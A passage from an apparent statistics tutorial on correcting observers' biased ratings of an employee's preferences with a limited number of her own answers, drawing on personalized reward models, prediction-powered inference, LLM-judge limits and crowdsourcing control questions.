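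But for employees in general, the best prediction lies between the value found by solving the line backwards and the average, because some low ratings are due to C_k and not to a low T_k. Suppose the employees' own probabilities of accepting Oslo average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and C_k has a standard deviation of 0.09. Mean ratings then have a standard deviation of √(0.6² × 0.20² + 0.09²) = 0.15, and the slope for predicting the employees' own probabilities from ratings is 0.6 × 0.20²/0.15² = 1.07. Ana's rating is 0.30 below the average of 0.80, so her predicted probability is 0.80 − 1.07 × 0.30 = 0.48.

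Ana's true probability is 0.20. The prediction of 0.48 is right on average for employees whose colleagues rate them at 0.50, but she is unlike most of them. Borrowed data generally has this weakness, because it moves the prediction for an unusual person towards the typical value for people unlike her.

The transfer therefore depends on Ana being *exchangeable* with the earlier targets, meaning that nothing the employer has recorded about her gives it reason to expect a larger or smaller bias for her than for them. This would fail if the others had worked with their raters for ten years and Ana arrived last month. It could also fail if the sixty were volunteers, since people who talk openly about what they want may be both more willing to answer and easier to judge. The observers should be the same people or come from the same pool, and the questions, scale and kinds of offer should also match.

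Even a few of Ana's own answers can contradict this assumption. With four anchors, the difference between her measured bias and 0.08 should have a standard deviation of √(0.10² + 0.20²) = 0.22. A measured bias of 0.60 would be more than two standard deviations above 0.08, so the employer should suspect that she is a special case.

Borrowing other people's data is easiest when observers err in the same direction about nearly everyone, as language models sometimes do. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) asked five models and three people which known facts about a user should influence the answer to a given request. Each person marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40% to 60%. The models agreed with one another (a mean kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) much more than with the people (0.30). Training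 a small model on the human judgments raised the share of its selections that people also considered relevant from 27% to 61%. But the three people were judging for users they had never met, so the training brought the model closer to other observers, not necessarily to the users.

### Learning the features from others and the weights from the target

Observers' ratings are not needed at all if other people's choices show what there is to care about. Suppose every option i has a short list of features, f(i), and every person has a list of weights, **w**, for how much they like or dislike each one. The person's utility for the option is

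utility = **w** · f(i) = w_1 f_1(i) + w_2 f_2(i) + ...

(These weights are unrelated to the projection weight w.) The probability that the person prefers option A to option B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−**w** · (f(A) − f(B))))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Developers of language models commonly use it to train a *reward model*, which scores answers by how much people would like them. An ordinary reward model uses one set of weights for everybody.

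The feature *company* is 1 for work in a group and 0 for work alone, and the feature *pay* is the extra monthly salary in thousands of euros. Suppose the other employees' choices suggest four types of people, with a weight of either 2 or −2 on company and either 1 or 3 on pay. Before Ana answers, each type has a probability of 25%.

The employer first asks whether she would rather work in a group for 500 euros extra or alone at normal pay. She chooses to work alone. It then raises the extra pay to 1,000 euros, and she still chooses to work alone. Multiplying the probabilities of the two answers for each type and dividing by the total gives the last column:

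| Weights (company, pay) | Probability of her first answer | Probability of her second answer | Probability of this type afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.5% |
| (2, 3) | 0.03 | 0.01 | less than 0.1% |
| (−2, 1) | 0.82 | 0.73 | 77.7% |
| (−2, 3) | 0.62 | 0.27 | 21.8% |

After two answers, the probability that Ana dislikes company is more than 99%, and it is fairly likely that pay matters less to her than it might. Suppose the employer now offers her 800 euros extra to lead a team instead of continuing her present solitary work. The four types would accept with probabilities of 0.94, 0.99, 0.23 and 0.60. Averaging these, weighted by the last column, gives a probability of 0.31 that Ana accepts. An employer who assumed that Ana was like her colleagues, with weights of 2 and 1, would have predicted 0.94.

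Two answers were enough in the example only because it allows just four types and the features are already known. In practice the weights can take any value, and a computer has to learn the features from other people's choices.

### Where the features come from

In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) start with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each pair of answers. Each entry is 1 or 0, depending on which answer the person preferred. They look for a small number of features, and a set of weights for each person, that together reproduce the table as closely as possible. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, gives a first approximation. A neural network then refines the features so that it can compute them for answers nobody has judged.

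The solution is not unique. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves all the predictions the same, and features can also be mixed with one another without changing them. A learned feature therefore need not correspond to anything as clear as "company". Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large weights to keep the numbers from becoming extreme.

This method works only if several people judge the same pairs. In PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's preferences between chatbot answers, they did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues added judgments from language models used to simulate users. Ana's employer can avoid this problem by asking different employees about the same offers.

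Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, use the same kind of model and analyse how many people should supply the data. With m people giving n answers each, their bound on the gap between a model's average error in the data and its average error in the whole population is, for large m, roughly proportional to

√( (V_within/n + V_between) / m )

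V_within measures how much the error varies between one person's answers, and V_between measures how much the average error varies between people. More answers per person reduce only the V_within term. If the two variances are equal, 2,400 people with one answer each give a bound about 4.5 times smaller than 60 people with 40 answers each. However, the features depend on which preferences go together, and a single answer per person cannot show that, so this comparison is not a recommendation to collect only one answer from each person.

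The training data also needs to identify who gave each answer. Barreto and colleagues learned features from everyone's answers without distinguishing between people, then fitted only the weights to each new user. This did no better than a model with no personalisation. Features that predict what people like on average may leave out the things they disagree about, such as whether company is good or bad.

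### How well a few choices work

Each artificial user in that experiment liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, including its length and the number of adverbs. The researchers tested the model on 500 users whose answers had not been used to learn the features. With ten choices from a new user, the model predicted about 70% of that user's other choices correctly. Two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance when given the same ten choices as examples. This seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 predicted patients' choices better when given ten sample answers. The results may differ because a taste for adverbs is harder to guess from examples than a patient's attitude to treatment.

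Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers, each of whom compared two answers to each of 30 prompts. The researchers used the first 15 comparisons to estimate the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's usual answer and a version of it adapted to those weights. The volunteers did not know that the comparisons were divided this way. They preferred the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57.4% to 76.6%).

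This is encouraging, especially since the features came from simulated users. But a win rate doesn't measure accuracy in predicting choices. If the adaptation improved the answers in a way everyone likes, it would also win more than half the time. Giving each volunteer answers adapted to someone else's weights would show how much of the 67% was due to personal taste.

The choice of questions also affects how many are needed. Shenfeld and colleagues pick the comparison whose outcome is most uncertain under the current weights. In a test on simulated data, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. But these questions are not a random sample of the list, so Ana's employer would also need some randomly drawn ones to correct the average.

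*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses even fewer choices. It connects 10,000 simulated users to the answers each liked or disliked, so two users who never judged the same pair can still be linked through others. It builds a new user's profile by averaging the profiles of linked users, giving more weight to those whose predicted preferences fit the new user's choices. Each user gave eight judgments when there were two groups, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, and 16 when there were four groups.

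For new users, the smaller of two personalised models was right 63.9% of the time with two groups, compared with 62.8% for a model that treated everyone alike. With four groups, the figures were 61.6% and 55.7%. Personalisation helped little with two groups because they agreed on many pairs. Among existing users, the uniform model was right on 74.5% of the pairs where the two groups agreed. Its overall accuracy did not show that it was no better than chance, at 49.9%, on the pairs where they disagreed and knowing the user would help.

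These accuracies are for answers that nobody had judged before. For users and answers already in the network, the part of the method that links users to answers was right on 85% to 90% of the remaining pairs. That may be closer to the employer's situation, because the list of offers is fixed and other employees can judge the same ones. But real employees would be less consistent than Choi and colleagues' simulated users and would not fall neatly into two or four groups.

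### When the target is unlike everyone else

Other people's choices predict Ana's less well if she is unusual. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight methods on three datasets, two of them synthetic. In one synthetic dataset, eight reward models stood in for users, one of which agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A model trained on everyone's pooled preferences failed to predict this user's preferences. A model trained only on this user's data succeeded, but such a model needs a lot of data. A method that combined shared and personal information was only partly successful.

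With 30 to 300 choices from a new user, borrowing the model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than no personalisation. So copying the preferences of the colleague most like Ana is not a good shortcut. A method trained to adapt to new people from a few examples did much better, and was nearly as accurate as models trained on a user's complete data.

The only human preferences in Dong and colleagues' comparison were five annotators' judgments of summaries of Reddit posts. Nearly all the methods performed about equally well on these judgments, including the one without personalisation. Each annotator agreed with the majority 81% to 87% of the time, which left little room for personalisation to help. The large gains came on the synthetic data, where the users disagreed more and were perfectly consistent.

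Another weak result comes from Zhang, Liu and August. They asked three people to compare generic answers with answers adapted to known facts about a user, and collected 1,101 ratings of which was better. Raters judged the adapted answer no better in 54.6% of cases. Reward models trained on these ratings reached a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with them, where 1 would mean ranking the answers in the same order as the raters.

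Noisy ratings may be part of the problem, since the raters' agreement was low (a correlation of 0.325), but they do not explain all of it. If the correlation between any two raters is 0.325, the average of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.325/(1 + 2 × 0.325) = 0.59. A perfect model of what the three have in common would correlate with that average at about √0.59 = 0.77. The trained models fell well short of this.

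The result shows how hard it is to learn from observers how valuable a personalised answer is. Zhang and colleagues trained one model for all users, and the raters were not the users themselves, so the result does not show that fitting weights to a person's own choices fails. They suggest that the person receiving the answer should ideally judge it, which is also the reason for asking Ana.

### Subtracting a bias or replacing the weights

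Both approaches can give the same prediction. Suppose Ana's weights are −2 for company and 1 for pay, but her colleagues rate offers as if her weights were 2 and 1. Her colleagues therefore overrate every group offer by 4 on the logit scale. They rate the team leadership with 800 euros extra at a logit of 2.8, or a probability of 0.94. Subtracting 4 gives −1.2, or a probability of 0.23, which matches the prediction from Ana's own weights.

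The predictions differ when the colleagues know something that the features leave out. Suppose Ben would be on the team, and the colleagues, who know that Ana likes him, raise their rating from 0.94 to 0.98, a logit of 3.9. Subtracting the bias of 4 gives −0.1, or a probability of 0.47. This corrected prediction still reflects what the colleagues know about Ben. A model that replaces the observers' weights and uses only company and pay would still predict 0.23, because it discards the colleagues' knowledge along with their errors.

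The second approach works better when the colleagues know little about Ana or base their ratings almost entirely on their own wishes. It can also predict her reaction to offers that no colleague has rated. But it can only represent tastes that the learned features cover. If none of the sixty employees has a sick parent, the features learned from their choices may not include being able to get home within an hour, and no weighting of those features could then explain why Ana refuses Oslo.

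The employer can combine the two by using the colleagues' mean rating as one more feature, as in the calibration regression, and shrinking Ana's coefficients towards those fitted to other employees. If the ratings helped predict the other employees' choices, the regression starts by giving them weight for Ana too. Her own answers then shift the weight towards the ratings or the other features, whichever predict her choices better.

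## How many anchor choices are needed

Ana is willing to answer about a hundred questions. Whether that is enough depends on what the employer wants to correct. Estimating one bias for the whole list takes about sixty answers, and estimating a separate bias for each kind of offer takes several times as many. Correcting every offer individually would take more questions than Ana would tolerate.

### One bias for the whole list

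Let s be the standard deviation of the gap between Ana's choice and her colleagues' mean rating. The average gap over n randomly drawn anchors has a 95% margin of 1.96 s/√n. If the employer wants a margin of h, it needs

n = (1.96 s / h)²

With s = 0.40, a margin of 0.10 requires 62 anchors and a margin of 0.05 requires 246. Halving the margin quadruples the count. The length of the list of offers matters much less. With 2,000 offers, the correction for a finite list lowers the two counts to 60 and 219, and with 200,000 offers it makes almost no difference.

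The right margin h depends on the decision. If the employer would plan the same way whether Ana accepts 35% or 55% of the offers, a margin of 0.10 around 45% is enough.

If the true bias equals the margin, the interval excludes zero only about half the time, so an employer with a margin of 0.10 will often miss a bias of 0.10. To notice the bias 80% of the time, the usual target for statistical *power*, the employer has to replace 1.96 in the formula with 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. It then needs 126 anchors to detect a bias of 0.10, but only 44 to detect one of 0.17, the size it estimated for Ana's colleagues.

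### Why more colleagues hardly change the count

Could the employer save Ana some questions by asking more colleagues? The variance of the gap has three parts:

s² = (average of t_i(1 − t_i)) + (variance of c_i) + (variance of e_ij) / J

The first part exists because Ana answers yes or no even when she is undecided, and random errors in her answers would add to it. The second part is the variation in the shared bias from one offer to the next. Only the third part depends on J, the number of colleagues. (The individual biases add the same amount to every offer's mean rating, so they shift the average gap without affecting its spread.)

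Suppose again that the shared bias has a standard deviation of 0.20 across offers and the colleagues' random errors have a standard deviation of 0.25. With twelve colleagues, s² = 0.16, of which 0.115 comes from Ana's indecision, 0.040 from the shared bias and 0.005 from the colleagues' random errors. For a margin of 0.10, the employer would need 84 anchors with one colleague, 68 with three, 62 with twelve and 60 with any number above a few dozen. Going from one colleague to twelve reduces the number of anchors by 22, and adding more colleagues reduces it by at most 2 more.

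### Groups and regressions

If the bias differs between kinds of offer, the formula applies to each kind separately. Within social offers and within solitary offers, s was about 0.35, so each kind needs 48 anchors for a margin of 0.10. Ana's hundred answers would be just enough for two kinds. With ten kinds, the employer would need 480 answers or have to accept shrunken estimates.

Comparing two groups requires even more anchors, because the difference between their estimated biases has twice the variance of either estimate. A margin of 0.10 for the difference requires 95 anchors in each group.

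For a regression, what matters is the number of coefficients, k, relative to the number of anchors. If the equation has the right form, the sampling error in its predictions has an average variance of s²k/n across the anchors. With k equal groups this is just the familiar rule, since each group has n/k anchors. For other offers from the same list the error is a little larger. When the features are normally distributed it is close to

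typical error = s √(k / (n − k − 1))

The table uses s = 0.35 throughout.

| Coefficients (k) | Typical error with 40 anchors | Typical error with 100 anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

With 40 anchors and 20 coefficients, the corrections would be off by 0.36 on average, which is about twice the bias they are supposed to remove.

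An extra coefficient can still improve the correction if it captures a real difference. Suppose two equally large groups have biases that differ by d. A single constant is then wrong by d/2 in each group, while a second coefficient adds about s²/n to the variance. The second coefficient therefore reduces the mean squared error when d is above 2s/√n, or 0.11 with 40 anchors. The biases for social and solitary offers differ by 0.38, which is well above this threshold. The employer should leave out a feature that shifts the bias by only 0.05, even if sure that the effect exists.

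More anchors reduce only these errors, not the ones that come from features nobody recorded, such as whether Ben is on the team.

### How many answers the ratings save

The employer could also ignore the ratings and estimate Ana's acceptance rate from her answers alone. If the list is long and the employer gives the ratings the weight that minimizes the variance, using them multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between ratings and choices. Without the ratings, the employer would therefore need 1/(1 − r²) times as many answers to reach the same variance.

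| Correlation r | Gain | Anchors that do the work of 100 answers alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 75 |
| 0.6 | 1.56 | 64 |
| 0.75 | 2.29 | 44 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 19 |

Most yes-or-no choices cannot reach the values in the last row. Ana's answers have a variance of about 0.25, of which 0.115 comes from her indecision. Even colleagues who knew her exact probability of saying yes to each offer could not predict that part, so r cannot exceed about 0.73 and the gain cannot exceed 2.2. For r to reach 0.9, Ana would have to be about 95% certain of every answer, and her colleagues would have to know which way she leaned each time.

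Small correlations help very little. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated language-model judges of varying quality on 1,000 items, with between 15 and 200 human labels. When r² was below about 0.2, the judge reduced the number of human labels needed by less than a factor of 1.25 for every type of data. The paper's rule of thumb is to look for an r² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a factor of 1.67. The r² for Ana's colleagues is 0.36, slightly below that threshold.

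*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) turns this gain into formulas for planning a study. As a rule of thumb, ratings reduce the number of answers needed by a fraction of about r², as Gao and colleagues also found. To have an 80% chance of detecting that Ana's acceptance rate differs from one half by 0.10, the employer would need 197 answers without the ratings and 126 with them. The paper gives similar formulas for comparing two groups, for odds ratios and for regression coefficients. For paired comparisons, such as the same posting with and without a signing bonus, the relevant r is the correlation between predicted and actual differences. Ana's colleagues might predict those differences well but her answers overall poorly, or the reverse.

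The savings varied across three medical datasets. To estimate the average blood pressure of a population, the standard design required 187 measured patients. Predictions from age, weight and similar data had an r² of 0.22 to 0.26 and reduced this to between 142 and 149. In a study of how common melanoma is among images of skin lesions, the best of three classifiers distinguished melanomas from harmless lesions fairly well, but it reduced the required sample only from 1,334 to 1,296. Its r² stayed below 0.05 because only 1.8% of the images showed a melanoma. Ana's colleagues would have the same difficulty with a kind of offer that she almost never accepts.

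In the third dataset, gene activity predicted the type of a pancreatic cell almost perfectly, with an r² of 0.98. By the rule of thumb, about 16 labels could replace 785, but the exact formula gave 306. The exact figure was higher because Chen and colleagues had assumed that only 500 unlabelled cells were available, which is an imprecise sample of all such cells. In their simulations, the gain levelled off once there were 10 to 20 unlabelled cases for each labelled one. This limit doesn't affect Ana's employer if it cares only about the 2,000 offers on its list, because it has ratings for all of them.

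Chen and colleagues found that the formulas were least reliable below about 25 labels. With 20 labels and very accurate yes-or-no predictions, the formulas overstated the power by about 10%. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) found the same overconfidence that Mani and colleagues did when weights were estimated, so the researchers fixed the weight at 1 when they compared interval widths with 40 or fewer human labels.

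Ratings also take time. If each of the 24,000 estimates took ten seconds, Ana's colleagues would spend 67 hours on them, and an employer with 40 anchors would gain only as much precision as from asking Ana roughly 22 more questions. That is far too much work if the employer only wants the average, unless a language model does the rating. The ratings are more useful when the employer wants to know about particular offers that Ana never saw.

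*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends a simpler first step: using the scores to organise the human sample. Further correction should then be used only if it is shown to improve the result at the full cost of the evaluation. Ana's employer could sort the offers into five equal bands by rating, ask her about eight offers from each band and average her answers. If the ratings are evenly spread and her acceptance rate rises with them in a straight line, the variance is only about 2% larger than with the best-weighted correction. The sampling therefore provides most of the benefit without requiring the employer to estimate a weight.

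### When the judge knows no more than the model it judges

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, under certain conditions, a language-model judge can replace at most half of the human labels needed to evaluate a model. In their setting, the judge marks each of the model's answers as right or wrong, and a small set of true labels corrects the judge's average. If the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can give a more precise estimate than twice as many true labels would give alone, however many answers the judge marks.

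For example, suppose the model and the judge each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge marks an answer wrong whenever it differs from its own. In the best case, their mistakes fall on different questions. The judge then catches all ten of the model's mistakes but also marks ten correct answers wrong, so half of the answers it marks wrong are correct. The correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones is 0.67, and the gain is 1.8. If some of their mistakes coincided, the judge would approve those wrong answers and the gain would be smaller.

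The limit holds in a slightly weaker form when the judge gives graded scores. In experiments on MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MT-Bench (conversations), Dorner and colleagues found gains above two only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones.

Ana's case is different because her colleagues are predicting her choices, not checking the answers of someone who may know more than they do. No theorem rules out reducing the number of answers needed from her by more than half. But their predictions would need a correlation above 0.71 with her choices, which is almost the highest they could reach given how undecided Ana is.

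Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge's rate of agreement with the truth is the wrong number to use when planning how many anchor choices to collect. A judge that agrees with the true marks 85% of the time can still overstate or understate the average by up to 0.15. If Ana refused 90% of offers of some kind, a colleague who always predicted "refuse" would be right 90% of the time, but his predictions would have no correlation with her choices, so they would not reduce the number of questions she needs to answer.

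Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, ask when a fixed number of human labels is better spent on correcting a judge than on estimating the answer directly. They use an older correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests. Let p be the share of cases that the judge marks positive, q_1 the probability that it recognises a true positive, and q_0 the probability that it recognises a true negative. Then

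corrected share = (p + q_0 − 1) / (q_0 + q_1 − 1)

Suppose the colleagues predict "accept" for 60% of the offers, and they recognise 90% of the offers Ana would accept and 70% of those she would refuse. The corrected share of offers she would accept is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.50.

The employer has to estimate q_0 and q_1 from anchors, and dividing by 0.6 magnifies the errors in those estimates. With 200 anchors, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 0.09, compared with 0.07 from Ana's 200 answers alone. If q_0 and q_1 are equal, the judge helps only when both are above 0.85. Just above 0.85, it helps only if the true share is near one half, and at 0.90 it helps for shares between 0.17 and 0.83.

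Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

This break-even point is specific to the formula and does not apply to judges in general. In the example, the prediction-powered estimate with the best weight would have a margin of about 0.05, which is smaller than the margin from Ana's answers alone. Lee and colleagues accept the extra noise because their formula still works when the share of positives differs between the anchors and the full list, as long as q_0 and q_1 are the same in both. The employer does not need that protection when drawing anchors at random from the list.

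### Control questions and individual biases

The best-known theory of how many known answers to collect comes from crowdsourcing, where companies pay many strangers to do small tasks. Companies often include *control questions*, whose answers they already know, to check how reliable each worker is. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler study how many control questions a company should use if each worker can answer only ℓ questions in total. With more control questions, the company learns more about the workers but gets fewer answers to the questions it needs answered.

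In their basic model, a worker's answer is the true value plus that worker's own constant bias plus random noise with variance σ². The *two-stage estimator* first averages each worker's errors on k control questions, then subtracts that average from the worker's other answers and takes the mean over workers. If R workers answer each of the remaining questions, the mean squared error is

(σ²/R) × (1 + 1/k)

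Each additional control question lowers the second factor but also lowers R, because workers have fewer answers left to give. The best k is close to √ℓ. For workers with 100 answers each, the exact optimum is 9 control questions. If workers also differ in how noisy they are, the best k is closer to √(3ℓ).

The *joint estimator* finds the true values and worker biases that together best explain all the answers, including those to questions with unknown answers. Comparing two workers' answers to the same questions shows how their biases differ, even if nobody knows the right answers, so the control questions mainly have to fix the overall level. The best number of control questions, k, falls to about ℓ/√n_t, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and n_t is the number of questions with unknown answers. For 100 answers per worker and 2,000 such questions, the best k is about 2. Liu and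 colleagues derived this for questions assigned to workers at random, which links all the workers through shared questions.

The joint estimator depends more on its assumptions than the two-stage estimator does. Liu and colleagues simulated workers with individual biases but analysed the answers with a model that allowed only for differences in noise. The joint estimator then needed almost half of all answers to come from control questions and was still less accurate than the two-stage estimator. The square-root rule still held for the two-stage estimator.

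They also used two sets of real data. In one, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items. In the other, 386 people predicted the point differences in 245 American football games. The theory predicted the best number of control questions well for football. For prices, its prediction was too low, but this increased the error only slightly.

The price data are more relevant here because every student underestimated the prices. The model can represent this by giving every worker a negative bias, but its formulas assume that workers' remaining errors are independent. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* asked about the extreme case in which the whole crowd is wrong by the same amount, and the reply was that at least one control question is then necessary. That is the minimum for estimating the shared bias, and one answer from Ana would leave a margin of 0.78.

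When the shared bias also varies from offer to offer, errors on the control questions no longer average out over workers. If all twelve colleagues overrate the same nine anchors more than they overrate other offers, all twelve estimated biases are too high. Adding different anchors reduces this error, but adding colleagues who rate the same nine does little. The employer's situation also differs from that of a crowdsourcing company, which already has the answers to its control questions and pays for the workers' time. The employer already has the colleagues' ratings and has to ask Ana for each answer. The formula with s and h is therefore the right one for Ana. The nine anchors that the square-root rule gives for 100 answers would leave a margin of 0.26 on the shared bias.

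### Which answers to use as examples

A recent study of search results suggests that far fewer answers might be enough. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write short programs that grade how relevant a text is to a search query. They measured how well the programs' grades agreed with those of trained human assessors using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without any of the assessors' grades for a query, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.65 on three collections.

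Giving the model 16 graded texts for the query before it wrote the programs raised alpha by between 0.096 and 0.166. The first four texts, one for each grade, produced more than half of this gain, raising alpha by between 0.054 and 0.104. Going from 12 to 16 texts added only between 0.003 and 0.024. In separate runs with 64 graded texts, alpha was somewhat higher still on most of the study's seven collections, though some of these differences were too small to distinguish from the variation between runs.

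The choice of texts shown to the model mattered more than their number. Showing it three texts from the top of a keyword search changed alpha by at most 0.031, probably because they did not cover all the grades. In another test, only about 5 of the 64 examples per query were relevant, compared with half of the texts the programs had to grade. Agreement on whether a text was relevant fell from 0.50 with no examples to between 0.33 and 0.38. Telling the model that its examples contained too few relevant texts recovered only part of the loss.

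Unlike Ana's anchors, these examples were used by the model to learn where the assessors drew the line between grades, and one good example of each grade helps a lot with that. Estimating an average bias to within 0.10 takes about sixty random anchors, because the error shrinks only with the square root of their number. A varied set of examples is also unsuitable for estimating an average unless the employer weights it. In one collection, more than half of the examples were relevant but only 3.5% of the documents were, and a classifier trained on those examples marked far too many documents as relevant.

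It is also hard to choose a balanced set of anchors in advance. Agichtein and colleagues picked equal numbers of texts from each grade, which was possible only because assessors had already graded everything. They say that their results show how much a given number of labels *can* help. Ana's employer doesn't know which offers she would accept until it asks her, so it cannot start by picking five of those and five she would refuse. It can choose offers with low, middling and high ratings and hope that her answers vary as well. If it shows those answers to a language model that rates the rest of the list, it should measure the remaining bias with anchors the model has not seen, or use cross-fitting.

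### From a pilot to a final number

The employer does not know s or r in advance, so it has to start with a pilot. About 25 randomly drawn offers are a sensible minimum because the formulas work poorly with fewer. Suppose the gaps in the pilot have a standard deviation of 0.42. For a margin of 0.10, the formula gives 68 anchors. The 25 pilot answers count towards the 68 because the pilot offers were drawn at random from the same list, so Ana has 43 questions left.

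A pilot of this size gives only a rough idea of s. If the true value is 0.40, estimates from 25 anchors commonly fall between about 0.3 and 0.5, which would imply a need for 35 to 96 anchors. The correlation is even less certain. With an observed r of 0.6, the 95% interval runs from about 0.27 to 0.80, so the gain from the ratings could be from 1.08 to 2.8. Good ratings in the pilot are therefore not enough reason for the employer to cancel half of Ana's questions.

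If the employer wants only Ana's acceptance rate, it needs at most 97 answers for a margin of 0.10, even if the ratings are worthless and it ignores them. This is because the standard deviation of a yes-or-no answer is never above 0.50. Ana has offered a hundred answers, which is enough. A margin of 0.05 needs at most 385.

After 68 answers, the employer recalculates s and the margin. If s is 0.40, the margin is 0.095 and the employer can stop. If s is 0.45, the margin is 0.107 and Ana has ten more questions to answer. If the employer is correcting each group separately, it repeats the calculation within each group and continues only with the groups whose margins are still too wide.

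The employer should choose h before it starts and decide when to stop based only on the margin, not on the estimated bias. If it checked after every answer and stopped as soon as the bias looked significant, it would often wrongly find a bias in colleagues who had none. Stopping when the margin is small enough is much safer, though it slightly favours samples in which the gaps happen to be similar. Recalculating only once or twice, after a reasonably large pilot, keeps that effect small.

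## When the target's choices contain random error

Ana accepts a Saturday shift on Monday. On Thursday, having forgotten the question, she turns the same shift down, although nothing about the shift or her life has changed. If the employer wants to predict her next answer, it has to account for this inconsistency. She accepts such shifts about half the time, so t_i is about 0.5, and the earlier margins of error already allow for the chance in each answer. But if the employer wants to know whether she would rather work or have the Saturday off, one of her two answers was wrong.

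These random errors occur independently each time she answers. They differ from mistakes she makes every time she faces an offer, which repeating the question cannot reveal.

### Noise in numerical answers

Random error does the least harm when Ana reports a number. Suppose she rates how much she wants each offer on the same scale as her colleagues, and her report is t_i + u_i, where the noise u_i averages zero and is unrelated to the offer or the colleagues' ratings. The mean gap is still an unbiased estimate of the shared bias, but the noise raises the variance of each gap from s² to s² + σ_u², where σ_u is the standard deviation of the noise, and this widens the interval.

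If Ana gave exact numerical reports, s² would no longer include the variance that comes from forcing an undecided person to say yes or no. It would include only the variation in the shared bias (0.040) and the colleagues' random errors (0.005), so a margin of 0.10 would require 18 anchors. If her reports contained noise with a standard deviation of 0.20, the same margin would require 33.

The employer could ask her about each offer twice and average the two reports, which halves the variance of the noise. It would then need only 25 offers, but 50 answers. Asking about a new offer improves an estimate of average bias more than repeating a question does.

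The noise can average zero only if errors can go in both directions. If Ana's true rating of an offer is 1.0, the maximum, any error makes the rating she gives too low. A yes-or-no answer is always at one end of its scale, so this problem affects every anchor that uses yes-or-no answers.

### Noise in yes-or-no answers

Let p be the share of offers that Ana wants to accept, and let q be her *choice error rate*, the probability that she gives the opposite answer to the one she prefers. She accepts the offers she wants with probability 1 − q and the others with probability q, so

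share accepted = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p) = q + (1 − 2q)p

With an error rate of 0.15, a true share of 0.80 becomes an observed share of 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.71. A true share of 0.05 becomes 0.185, while a share of 0.50 does not change. Random errors therefore pull every other share towards one half. If Ana's colleagues had correctly put the share at 0.80, the employer would wrongly conclude that they overrate her willingness by 0.09, and collecting more anchors would make the employer more confident in that conclusion.

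The errors also shrink differences. If Ana wants 80% of one kind of offer and 20% of another, she accepts 71% and 29%, so a 60-point difference looks like 42 points.

An employer that knows q can reverse the formula:

p = (share accepted − q) / (1 − 2q)

This is the same as counting each yes as (1 − q)/(1 − 2q) and each no as −q/(1 − 2q), or 1.21 and −0.21 when q is 0.15. The employer can use these numbers in place of 1 and 0 when computing the average gap, for the whole list or for each group. For Ana's 40 anchors, the share accepted falls from 0.45 to 0.43, and the estimate for the whole list falls from 0.43 to 0.41.

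The correction has little effect on the estimate here because Ana's share is close to one half, but it widens the margin from 0.12 to 0.18, even if the employer knows q exactly. A margin of 0.10 would now take 130 anchors instead of 62. In general, dividing by 1 − 2q multiplies the number of anchors needed by at least 1/(1 − 2q)², compared with error-free answers. This minimum is about 2 for an error rate of 0.15 and 4 for an error rate of 0.25. If the employer uses only Ana's answers, the factor equals the minimum when the true share is one half. With a true share of 0.80 and an error rate of 0.15, it is 2.6.

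Ana may not err equally often in both directions. If she finds it hard to say no, she might accept 95% of the offers she wants and 25% of those she doesn't. The more general formula is the correction by Rogan and Gladen from the previous section, which in these terms is

p = (share accepted − false yes rate) / (true yes rate − false yes rate)

If she accepts 0.45 of the offers, that now means she wants (0.45 − 0.25)/0.70 = 0.29 of them, much less than the 0.43 under equal error rates. The loss of precision is similar because the denominator is 0.70 in both cases.

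*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to language models that mark other models' exam answers. Claude Sonnet 5 marked 84% of GPT-5.5's answers accurately, yet correcting its marks would take about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample of the answers. GPT-5.5 had answered 81% of the questions correctly, so a marker that passed every answer would have been almost as accurate, like the colleague who always predicts "refuse".

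### Asking the same question twice

The employer can estimate q by asking Ana about some offers again. The *test-retest agreement*, a, is the share of answers that come out the same both times. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. If errors are independent and her preferences have not changed,

a = (1 − q)² + q²

which rearranges to

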